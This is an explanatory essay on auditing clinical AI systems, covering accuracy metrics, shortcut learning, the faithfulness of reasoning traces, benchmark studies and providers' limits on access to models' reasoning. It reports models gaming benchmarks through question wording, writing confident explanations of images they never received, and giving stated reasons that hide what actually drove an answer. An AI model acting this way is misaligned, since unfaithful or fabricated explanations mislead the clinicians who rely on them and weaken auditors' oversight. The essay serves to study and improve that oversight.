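# Auditing the reasoning of clinical AI as well as its accuracy

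## What clinical AI assurance is and what can be inspected

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that takes in patient data or a question about care and returns something a clinician may act on, such as a finding on a scan or a risk score. Clinical AI assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because a model that is safe enough to move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list may not be safe enough to report those scans on its own.

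An audit is one way to get the evidence. It is a structured examination of the system against criteria the auditor sets in advance, with a record of the evidence. Auditors can examine both the system's answers and its intermediate reasoning, which here means anything between input and answer that can be inspected.

### What clinical AI does now

Reading images is the longest-established use of clinical AI. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists AI devices going back to 1995. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts the total at about 1,450 by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a newer count of over 1,600.

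Most US hospitals run risk prediction models inside the electronic health record. For example, these models estimate an inpatient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or of being readmitted within a month of discharge.

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, have added a third use: answering clinicians' questions. The scale is considerable. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on a study in the journal *JAMA*, 952,008 US clinicians sent about 271 million questions to one platform, OpenEvidence, between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, which is where a clinician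 is worst placed to notice a bad answer. (Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use, not whether the answers were right.)

The newest use of language models is the agent, which chooses its own steps and calls on tools such as a record search. Duke University's health system runs one called Scout. A clinician types a question about one patient, and Scout searches notes, laboratory results and medication lists in several steps, then writes a reply with a citation for each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users over 11 months in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but some research agents place orders and prescribe drugs in a test copy of a record system.

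The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians in its 2026 survey used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023.

### How developers and regulators usually assess it

The usual assessment needs a test set of cases the model did not learn from and a reference answer for each case, which might come from a panel of specialists, a biopsy or the patient's later course. The assessor runs the system on every case and compares its final answer with the reference.

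Suppose a system reads 200 chest X-rays, 20 of which show pneumonia according to the reference. It flags 18 of the 20 scans with pneumonia and 9 of the 180 without, for a total of 27.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the reference. Here the system gets 18 + 171 = 189 of 200 right, or 94.5%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
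- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the disease whom the system leaves alone: 171 of 180, or 95%.
- **Calibration** is the match between the probabilities a system gives and how often the disease turns up. Suppose the system put the chance of pneumonia at 80% on 10 of the scans. If 8 of those 10 patients have it, the system is well calibrated at that level; if only 5 do, it is overconfident.

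Accuracy alone can make a system look much better than it is. A program that called every one of these scans clear would be 90% accurate but find no pneumonia, so assessors also report sensitivity and specificity. Calibration can only be measured across many predictions (far more than 10, in practice), so nobody can judge it from a single answer, however confident or uncertain that answer sounds.

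Assessors have relied on examination questions to test language models. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes a model's conclusion (the "reasoning outcome") from the path that leads to it (the "reasoning behaviour") and concludes that the great majority of work deals with the outcome. Examination scores now have little room to improve. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the model Darwin scored 100% on MedQA, a standard set of medical examination questions, in September 2026. Examination questions also poorly reflect how the models are used. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the *JAMA* study, points out that most published evaluations cover diagnosis and licensing-exam questions, so reliability on treatment and dosing, the larger part of real use, is mostly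 unknown.

A more direct test is to measure whether patients do better, but this is rarely done. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as death or readmission.

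A model's performance can decay with no change to its code, because laboratories change instruments, guidelines change, and the mix of patients shifts. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, therefore want hospitals to replace one-off validation with constant monitoring. They propose a review whenever, for example, the AUC falls by more than 5%. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.) This improves on testing once, but their numerical triggers all come from the model's input data, its scores and what later happened to the patients, so a hospital could monitor every trigger without learning how the model gets from a patient's data to a score.

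### Three things an auditor can examine

How much an auditor can learn about that depends on the type of system, because different systems leave different evidence behind.

An image classifier or a risk model produces only numbers, with no written reasoning, so the auditor has to work out which **features** it uses, such as the region of a scan or the blood result that moved the score. The popular tools SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Al-Horani and Tadesse warn that these explanations can differ between near-identical patients or make no clinical sense, giving a hospital little more than the appearance of transparency. Auditors still use evidence about features to detect when an image model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no valid clinical link to it. For example, a marker that one hospital's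 scanner prints in the corner of its images would be a shortcut if that hospital saw sicker patients.

A language model can produce a **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes on the way to its answer. Any clinician can read one without special tools and judge whether the facts are true and the steps follow. It is much less clear what the trace reveals about the model's inner workings. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) grades only "expressed" reasoning, because a plausible explanation may leave out whatever determined the answer.

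An agent leaves an **action log**, a record of what it retrieved and computed. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of realistic tasks in a medical record system, agents average 27 tool calls per task. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a patient received antibiotics within three hours of arriving, and it answers yes. If the log shows that the agent never opened the medication record, the answer is unsupported, whatever explanation accompanies it. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 750 patient cases. It logs every retrieval and calculation and requires a citation for each verdict, so that a reviewer can tell a defensible conclusion from a lucky guess without seeing the model's private reasoning.

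Logs are also limited, because they show that an agent opened a note but not how the model used it. Citations like Scout's are even weaker evidence of process. They identify the source of a claim without showing what the agent read and left out, or never looked for.

One product may offer all of this. For example, an agent might write a trace, leave a log, and call an image classifier that has to be examined through its features.

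### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

People who call an AI's reasoning "good" may mean that it is sound or that it is faithful. Reasoning is sound if its facts are true and a competent clinician would accept its inferences. It is faithful if the stated reasons reflect what produced the answer, even if those reasons are bad.

A hypothetical case shows how the accuracy of a model's answer can differ from the quality of its reasoning. A 61-year-old woman becomes suddenly short of breath ten days after a knee replacement. Her pulse is 115, her right calf is swollen, and her D-dimer, a blood marker of clot breakdown, is high. A language model reads her record and correctly answers "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung.

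The model's reasoning would be sound if it wrote that the patient's recent surgery, fast pulse and swollen calf together make a clot likely enough to scan her at once. It would instead be unsound if it wrote that her high D-dimer proves she has a clot. D-dimer also rises after surgery and with infection, so a high value in this patient is very weak evidence of a clot.

If a doctor has also already ordered a CT scan of her lung arteries and the order is in the record, the model may have inferred the diagnosis from that order. Neither version of the text mentions it.

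| | The findings in the text produced the answer | The scan order produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Text cites surgery, pulse and calf** | Sound and faithful | Sound but unfaithful |
| **Text says high D-dimer proves a clot** | Unsound but faithful | Unsound and unfaithful |

The answer is right in all four cells. A doctor who reads the text can tell which row the case belongs in, but not which column. Finding the column requires deleting the scan order, running the case again, and seeing whether the answer changes. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that testing faithfulness requires altering the evidence or the reasoning and observing the effect on the output.

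The top right cell is arguably the worst of the four. Readers trust the text because it reads like a good doctor's note, but the next patient with the same symptoms may have no scan on order. Unsound but faithful reasoning is at least useful to an auditor, who can see which mistake about D-dimer needs correcting.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

The table below sorts 100 cases for each of two invented systems, X and Y, by whether the reasoning is sound and whether the answer is correct. It does not cover faithfulness.

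| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Right for good reasons (X: 76, Y: 58) | Lucky guess or shortcut (X: 4, Y: 22) |
| **Wrong answer** | Fair judgement that later facts overturned (X: 8, Y: 8) | Plain error (X: 12, Y: 12) |

Both systems have an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy is the sum of the top row divided by the number of cases, so moving cases from the top left cell to the top right doesn't change it. Sensitivity and specificity have the same limitation, because they also compare only final answers with reference answers. Ordinary quality control is unlikely to help either, because a team that reviews its system's failures will check the 20 wrong answers but not the 80 correct ones.

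Cases in the bottom left cell, where the reasoning is sound but the answer is wrong, occur often in medicine. A patient can have every sign of a common illness and turn out to have a rare one. Jiang and colleagues want graders to judge a list of possible diagnoses by what the model could have known at that point, not by the diagnosis that emerged later. Measuring only accuracy encourages auditors to assume that right answers come from good reasoning, but it would also be a mistake to take every wrong answer as proof of bad reasoning.

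In August 2026, Chatrath and colleagues estimated how often cases fall in the top right cell for 16 agent systems, including leading commercial models and open-weight ones. The agents investigated hospital records and reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers counted only correct verdicts reached without breaking any of their rules against shortcuts (a measure they call defect-free accuracy), scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. The worst affected system broke at least one rule in reaching about one in five of its correct verdicts. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, for 25 types of question, so the figures miss any unsound reasoning that the rules don't cover.

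### What medical schools already do

Medical schools faced this problem with people long before it arose with software. In 1990 George Miller described clinical competence as a pyramid of four levels, from "knows" at the base through "knows how" and "shows how" to "does". *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the pyramid to sort the abilities of medical language models, with recall of facts at the bottom and the care of real patients at the top. A written multiple-choice exam tests the lower levels, so even a perfect score doesn't show competence at the upper ones.

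Medical educators have built separate instruments for the reasoning itself. The script concordance test gives a trainee a possible diagnosis and then a new finding, and asks how far the finding should shift the trainee's opinion. The Assessment of Reasoning Tool covers how a trainee gathers information, sums up the patient's problem and ranks the possible diagnoses. (Jiang and colleagues, among others, have drawn on these instruments to write scoring rubrics for language models.)

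The main reason to examine a trainee's reasoning as well as their answers is to predict how they will handle new cases. An examiner sees a trainee handle a few dozen cases and has to decide whether to trust that person with thousands of others, many of them unlike any in the examination. A right answer might come from memory, from ruling out the other options, or from luck, none of which will help much with an unfamiliar patient. Examining reasoning also helps with teaching, because a supervisor who knows that a trainee over-reads D-dimer results can correct that habit and prevent many related errors later.

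Examiners also have the advantage of being able to stop a trainee and ask "why?". A language model will answer that question fluently too, but Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model's account of itself should count only as supplementary evidence. They cite experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would alter their own output.

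## Why high accuracy may not be enough

The argument for examining reasoning as well as accuracy has four premises:

1. Different decision rules can get the same score on one test set.
2. Some of those rules stop working when the patients, the scanners or the record-keeping change.
3. The tests that developers run rarely include such changes.
4. Clinicians read and act on a system's explanation as well as its answer.

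The premises about rules, change and testing together imply that a system with a high accuracy score may not work at the next hospital. The premise about explanations implies that a system can also name the right disease and still mislead the clinician about the patient.

### Several rules can fit one test

Two different rules get the same score if they give the same answers on every test case. Only cases on which they disagree can distinguish them, and a test set from one hospital may contain none. Suppose a certain billing code appears in the records of all the hospital's patients who have a certain disease, and in no others. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the code will get the same score, and testing on another 10,000 of the hospital's patients won't distinguish them.

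Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found something close to this among commercial models. They used 1,141 diagnostic questions from the journal *JAMA*, each with a short case description and at least one medical image. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.84% and OpenAI's o3 scored 84.75%. The researchers then deleted the images and asked again. Gemini lost 9.9 percentage points and o3 lost only 2.1, so the two models had reached the same score while depending on the images to different degrees. (Gemini's larger loss isn't a mark against it. A model that uses the images ought to do worse without them.)

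*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. The team trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, the model beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had never received, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The patterns it had found in the wording of the questions were enough for the top score but would be useless on a real patient's scan.

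The researchers built that model to exploit the test, and nobody sells it. But they also tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since a good case history often points to the diagnosis. But the result means that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can read images.

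### What a shortcut costs when it stops working

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a model to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, half of which show melanoma. In 60% of cases, the model relies on the lesion's border and colours, and it is right 92% of the time. In the other 40%, it relies on whether someone has drawn a ring around the lesion in surgical ink. Doctors at this hospital ring the lesions that worry them, so relying on the ink gives the right answer 95% of the time.

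At a second hospital, nurses draw an ink ring around every lesion before they photograph it. The ink there carries no information about the diagnosis, and the model is right in only half of the cases where it relies on the ink.

- **At the first hospital:** (0.60 × 92%) + (0.40 × 95%) = 55.2% + 38.0% = **93.2%**
- **At the second hospital:** (0.60 × 92%) + (0.40 × 50%) = 55.2% + 20.0% = **75.2%**

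| Wrong answers per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model went by the lesion | 48 | 48 |
| Model went by the ink | 20 | 200 |
| **Total** | **68** | **248** |

By comparison, a plainer model that always goes by the lesion is right 92% of the time at both hospitals. A buyer who looked only at results from the first hospital would choose the ink model, which is 1.2 percentage points more accurate there, but at the second hospital it would give about three times as many wrong answers as the plainer model. The plainer model is better whenever the ink is right less than 92% of the time.

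Accuracy also gives little information about which patients are harmed. At the second hospital, the model diagnoses melanoma whenever it judges a lesion by the ink ring around it, so all 200 errors send healthy people for biopsies they don't need. At a third hospital where nobody uses ink, accuracy would again be 75.2%, but the 200 errors would be missed cancers.

Adding patients from elsewhere to the test set helps only if someone reports their results separately. If 90% of the test cases came from the first hospital and 10% from the second, the ink model would score 91.4% overall, which few people would question.

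### How often tests cover a change of hospital

Real hospitals differ in many ways that could have the same effect as the ink. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, gives the example of treatment protocols. It also cites a systematic review of 62 published AI models for COVID-19 that found none fit for clinical use, largely because the training data did not match the test data and nobody had validated the models prospectively. Image classifiers have also learned shortcuts from chest X-rays.

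Literature reviews suggest that developers seldom test for this. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, which covers models that write reports from scans, finds that researchers only occasionally test on cases unlike the training data. It recommends testing on data from new hospitals, new devices and later years. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a systematic review, warns that the rapid growth in papers about accuracy can make the technology look readier than it is. Developers may run tests that they don't publish, so the claim that they seldom test for this is better supported for published evaluations than for companies' internal work.

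Scores tend to fall when researchers change a test. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and swapped each image for one that made a different answer option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that had been reading the images should not have lost that much, although the researchers acknowledge that the new images may simply have been harder to read.

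### Replacing the right answer on an exam

A small change to exam questions tests whether a language model works out an answer or recognises it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, the correct answer had been "Reassurance", so a model that concluded that the patient needed only reassurance should have picked the new option.

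A clinician checked every altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers. (The paper's text and its table differ on which of these three lost the most.) DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least.

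Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models relied on matching patterns. That probably explains part of the drop in scores, but the altered questions are also harder. A test-taker can answer an original question by picking the best option listed, but must reject every familiar option in an altered one, with nothing to confirm the decision. Doctors might lose marks on the altered questions too, but the study did not test any. The results suggest that exam scores overstate how well these models cope when the expected answer is missing. They are weaker evidence that the models do no reasoning.

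Later models do better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) made the same change to 100 MedQA questions. The four models answered 92% to 96% of the original questions correctly. With the right option removed, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a wrong one in 18% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 12%, Grok 4.3 in 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6%. In Bedi's study, failure rates on the altered questions ranged from 16% to 57%.

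The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Afrasyab told the models in the prompt that one option might say the correct answer was missing, which makes the test easier. But Afrasyab kept all 100 questions, while Bedi's clinician had confirmed only 68 of 100, so some of the newer models' answers that were marked wrong may be defensible. The same four models chose a wrong option more often on a different exam set, MedMCQA, at rates of 25% to 41%.

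### Right answers with flawed explanations

Both of those studies score only final answers. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also examines the reasoning behind a model's correct answers. The model was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. It was given 207 multiple-choice questions from the NEJM's Image Challenge, a quiz for medical professionals. The prompt asked it to describe the image, give the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own fields, then graded each part of GPT-4V's responses with the journal's official explanations for reference.

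GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right. The physicians got 77.8% without looking anything up, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 95.2% when they could consult references. But of GPT-4V's correct answers, 35.5% came with at least one flaw in the explanation, which works out at about 60 of 169. Most of the trouble was in reading the image:

| Part of the explanation | Share of correct answers with a flaw in this part |
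|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% |

In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed at different angles, came from the same disease. A clinician who trusted this part of its explanation might have looked for a second illness.

The 35.5% is a rough figure. One physician graded each question, and when others regraded the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also tended to find more flaws. The weaker graders may have missed some flaws, but there are other possible explanations, since there were only nine physicians and each graded a different specialty.

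GPT-4V is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study exactly on current models. Newer studies show that models still misread images. In *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed models' reasoning on radiology teaching cases step by step. Of the 202 steps they labelled, 44 contained an error, and about three-quarters of those 44 involved a misunderstood image. Because these figures count steps rather than answers, they can't be compared directly with Jin's 35.5%.

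*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on image descriptions in November 2026. The researchers paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two computer-generated photographs of the same person. One photograph showed a sign of the disease the X-ray suggested, such as chickenpox blisters. The other showed something similar but unrelated, such as ordinary acne. The researchers also showed the models each photograph alone.

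The models made many errors on the unrelated photographs. The table gives the share of these photographs in which a model reported a clinically significant abnormality that wasn't there.

| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described a birthmark when it had only a photograph. When researchers added an X-ray that suggested an injury, it called the same mark bruising.

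Adding an X-ray that matched the photograph had the opposite effect, reducing the share of photographs on which GPT-6 Astra made an error from 15% to 2.5%. Reading one image in light of another therefore improves results when the findings agree and worsens them when they don't, so models that do this would score better on a test set of textbook cases. Banerjee and colleagues designed the photographs to trick the models, used only 40 of each kind, and did not grade the diagnoses. Their percentages show that current models still misdescribe images, but not how often a correct diagnosis rests on a misdescription.

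Clinicians also need help before the final diagnosis, when deciding what to test for. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham gave 21 language models 29 standard cases in stages during 2025. Technology Networks reports that all of the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but consistently did badly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier. A clinician who used one of them to decide which tests to order would be relying on this weaker skill.

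Readers can't tell from an explanation's tone whether its reasoning is sound. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems on 32 real cases chosen for their difficulty, and failed any response that reached the right option by misreading the scan. Only 47 of 224 responses passed, and the failing ones were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. Asking a second system would often not have helped, because most of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

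There is less direct evidence about what people do with explanations. Jin's physicians only graded them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate chatbot answers to 30 patients' questions, but did not track anyone's decisions. Explanations probably do make a difference, though, because when a physician asks OpenEvidence how to treat a patient, the reasons and warnings are often a large part of what the physician needs.

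### The case for relying on accuracy

Many people in medicine think this concern with reasoning is misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that medical knowledge of causes is often patchy or wrong, so insisting on systems that can explain themselves may mean accepting less accurate ones, which leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. He thinks a system's accuracy should instead be carefully validated for a specific task, and that hospitals should use it only for that task.

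The history of drugs supports London's argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed account of why it works. Treatments with plausible explanations have also harmed patients. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can lead to sudden death. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

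This is a good reply to anyone who says that a hospital must understand how a system works before using it, but a much weaker reply to the premise that several rules can fit one test. Doctors could rely on aspirin without knowing about the enzyme it acts on because it acts on the same enzyme in every hospital. The melanoma model's success depends on whether a hospital's staff mark lesions in ink. London's requirement of validation for each task does address this if "task" includes the setting, because the second hospital would then run its own test before using the model and discover the 75.2%. But it would have to test again whenever its staff changed how they photographed lesions, and it might not know that such a change called for a new test.

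### The comparison with human doctors

Clinicians' reasoning is opaque too. Zohny points out in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* that much clinical judgement depends on intuition and tacit expertise that doctors struggle to put into words. Patients still trust doctors because of their training and professional norms, and because doctors will discuss a decision when asked.

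Zohny's example of a more transparent alternative is AMIE, a Google research system that writes out its reasoning and cites clinical guidelines. In a blinded comparison with primary care physicians, AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines 89% to 93% of the time, against 75% to 81% for the physicians. Reviewers who had to choose a care plan for themselves or their family preferred AMIE's in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%. (The patients were simulated, and following guidelines is not the same as making people better.)

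In their comparison with doctors, Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' explanations, so we don't know whether 35.5% is worse than a dermatologist would do. Without a figure for doctors, it would be unfair to reject a system just because some of its correct answers have flawed explanations.

However, the comparison doesn't make the flaws harmless. Zohny accepts that AMIE's written steps may partly be after-the-fact justifications, and suggests giving more weight to its guideline citations, which a reader can check. A model's flaw can also affect far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it is repeated at every hospital that uses the model.

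The premise about explanations doesn't apply to some systems. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a model that uses vital signs from wearable sensors to predict which inpatients will deteriorate, up to 8 to 24 hours before the hospital's standard alerts. A nurse who gets the warning goes to see the patient, and the system gives no written rationale that could mislead anyone. The model might still depend on a shortcut, but that is a reason to test it at other hospitals rather than to require explanations.

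### Randomised trials as the better test

A randomised trial tests whether a system helps patients more directly than an audit of its reasoning does. Researchers randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without the system, then compare deaths, complications or other outcomes. Misleading explanations, ignored warnings and unnecessary biopsies can all affect the result, even if nobody thought to look for them. An audit of reasoning doesn't measure patients' health, which may not improve even if the system reasons well.

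A large trial across varied hospitals would largely address the objection that tests don't show how a system performs when conditions change. It would also measure what happens to patients, so there would be less need to speculate about how clinicians use explanations. Where such a trial exists, its results should count for more than an auditor's opinion of the system's reasoning.

Few outcome trials exist, as Lunde's search showed. Trials are also slow compared with how quickly the software changes. GPT-4V was new when Jin's team began testing it in October 2023, and by November 2026 Banerjee's team was testing GPT-6 Astra. A trial of the older model would be weak evidence about the newer one.

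Averages can hide failures in trials too. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size took part in a trial of the melanoma model and only one ringed every lesion. Overall accuracy would be 91.4%, the same as in the mixed test set, and the trial might well show an average benefit even though patients at that one hospital did worse. Researchers could compare hospitals, but a trial large enough to detect an average benefit is often too small to measure the effect reliably at each site.

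None of these objections undermines the premises about rules and change. The premise about testing describes current practice, but developers could make it false by testing more widely. The premise about explanations applies only to systems that give them, and how much harm flawed explanations cause is still unknown.

An audit can help testers decide which conditions to test a model under. Someone who accepts all four premises could still reasonably ask for testing at more hospitals instead, but nobody can test every hospital and every future change in practice, so someone has to choose which ones to try. An auditor who had found that the melanoma model relied on ink would know to test it at a hospital that circles every lesion and at one that circles none.

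## Planning an audit of reasoning

Before looking at any cases, an auditor has to decide and write down what claim to test, what evidence to inspect, what access to ask for, which cases to use and how to mark them. An auditor who changes these decisions after seeing the results can easily pass a bad system.

### A framework from 2022

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted a general method for auditing algorithms to medicine. Their audit has five stages:

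1. **Scoping:** state what the system is for and how it should affect care.
2. **Mapping:** trace the clinical pathway around the system and list the ways it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection:** gather the model (if available), descriptions of its data, and earlier test results.
4. **Testing:** look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients, and try altered inputs.
5. **Reflection:** decide whether to keep, change, limit or withdraw the system.

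One worked example is a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall, but an auditor who read through the errors noticed that many involved abnormal bones and joints. The audit team then labelled every such hip in the data and found that the program was wrong on 50% of them.

The framework already partly covers reasoning, since Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if it clearly came from a flawed process. But they wrote mainly about systems that return a label or a score. Language models can serve many purposes their developers never specified, and they reply in free text, which may be right in several ways. They also write out reasoning that an auditor could read, if the provider allows it.

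### Writing the claim

Developers of medical devices have to state an intended use. A general-purpose language model may have no such statement for the job a hospital has in mind, in which case the hospital and the auditor have to write one. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant for its emergency department. The claim might be:

> The assistant advises emergency doctors on which adults with a new headache and no head injury need investigation for a brain bleed. Among patients who have a bleed, no more than 1% receive advice whose reasoning contains an error that could lead the doctor to miss the bleed.

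This specifies the user, the patients, the kind of error and a limit. It does not cover use with children or use by patients at home, so passing the audit would not support either.

The limit applies only to patients who have a bleed. If 1 in 100 headache patients has one, an assistant that missed every bleed would still meet a 1% limit set on all headache patients.

The claim is about sound reasoning. Testing a claim about faithful reasoning would take different methods and sometimes more access.

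Liu and colleagues also want auditors to list any outcomes so serious that they should never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb. In this example, the list would include advising discharge for a patient whose scan report already describes a bleed.

### Choosing what to inspect

How a system works determines what the auditor inspects, and its product name is a poor guide to how it works. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by whether, while working on a case, intermediate findings change the next step, the model picks its own tools, and it looks up outside information. MEREDITH, a research system built from several language-model agents, is a fixed workflow by these criteria because it follows the same order of steps and uses the same tools in every case.

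| Type of system | What to inspect | Main type of audit |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier or risk model | Features | Alter the input and compare patient groups |
| Language model answering from text it is given | Reasoning trace, or the explanation in the answer | Grade the steps, then alter the evidence and run the case again |
| Fixed workflow that looks up sources and then answers | Retrieved passages and the answer | Check each claim against the passage it cites |
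| Agent that chooses its own steps | Action log | Compare what it looked up with what the case required |

Many products, such as an agent that calls an image classifier, need more than one row.

### What each level of access rules out

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Measure accuracy, grade any explanation in the answer, and see whether altered inputs change the answer | Finding errors in steps that the answer leaves out |
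| Summarised reasoning | Look for leads, such as a misread blood result | A reliable count of errors per step |
| Full reasoning trace | Grade every written step | Showing, by reading alone, that those steps produced the answer |
| Action log | Check what an agent opened, searched for and calculated | Knowing how the agent used what it found |
| Model weights (the numbers that define the model) | Edit the reasoning and rerun it, and study activity inside the network | A dependable translation of that activity into clinical reasons |

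Liu and colleagues thought that auditors could get most of the benefit of seeing a model's code and weights by submitting new cases and reading the outputs. This is reasonable for a classifier, because an auditor can investigate its features by altering images. It is less true of a language model, because an auditor can delete a finding from the record and run the case again but can't grade reasoning steps they haven't seen.

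Action logs are often easier to get than reasoning traces. When an agent searches a hospital's records, the request usually passes through software the hospital controls, so the hospital can log it even if the model's provider hides the reasoning.

### What the main providers return

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep the raw reasoning of their hosted models private and offer summaries instead.

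According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page covering models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On recent models, even the summary is off by default. OpenAI has much the same policy for GPT-6.2 Astra, and some customers must verify their organisation before they can use summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series, describes summaries that are also off by default and sometimes empty. Google has kept that default for the later Gemini 3.8 Flash.

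Summaries of a model's reasoning are a weak basis for grading. At Anthropic, a different model writes them, so a summary may contain a factual error that was not in the original reasoning, or may leave out a bad step. For OpenAI's models, the auditor can estimate how much is missing, because OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). If a model used 9,000 tokens to reach its advice and the summary has 200 words, most of the reasoning is missing.

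Another option is to ask the model to give reasons in its answer. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning this way. Asking which findings support the advice will probably work, but the auditor should test the prompt before relying on it. The explanation is written for the reader and may differ from the hidden trace. If doctors will see only that explanation, though, it is the right text to grade for errors that could mislead them.

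Providers also restrict experiments on the reasoning. To test whether a written step affects the answer, a researcher might change that step and let the model continue. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers cannot write the start of the model's reply, which rules out the simplest version of this test. If they edit an earlier message and send the model's later reasoning back with it, they get an error by default. On GPT-6.2 and later, OpenAI's system discards reasoning that follows an edited passage. Auditors can still alter the patient's record and start a new conversation.

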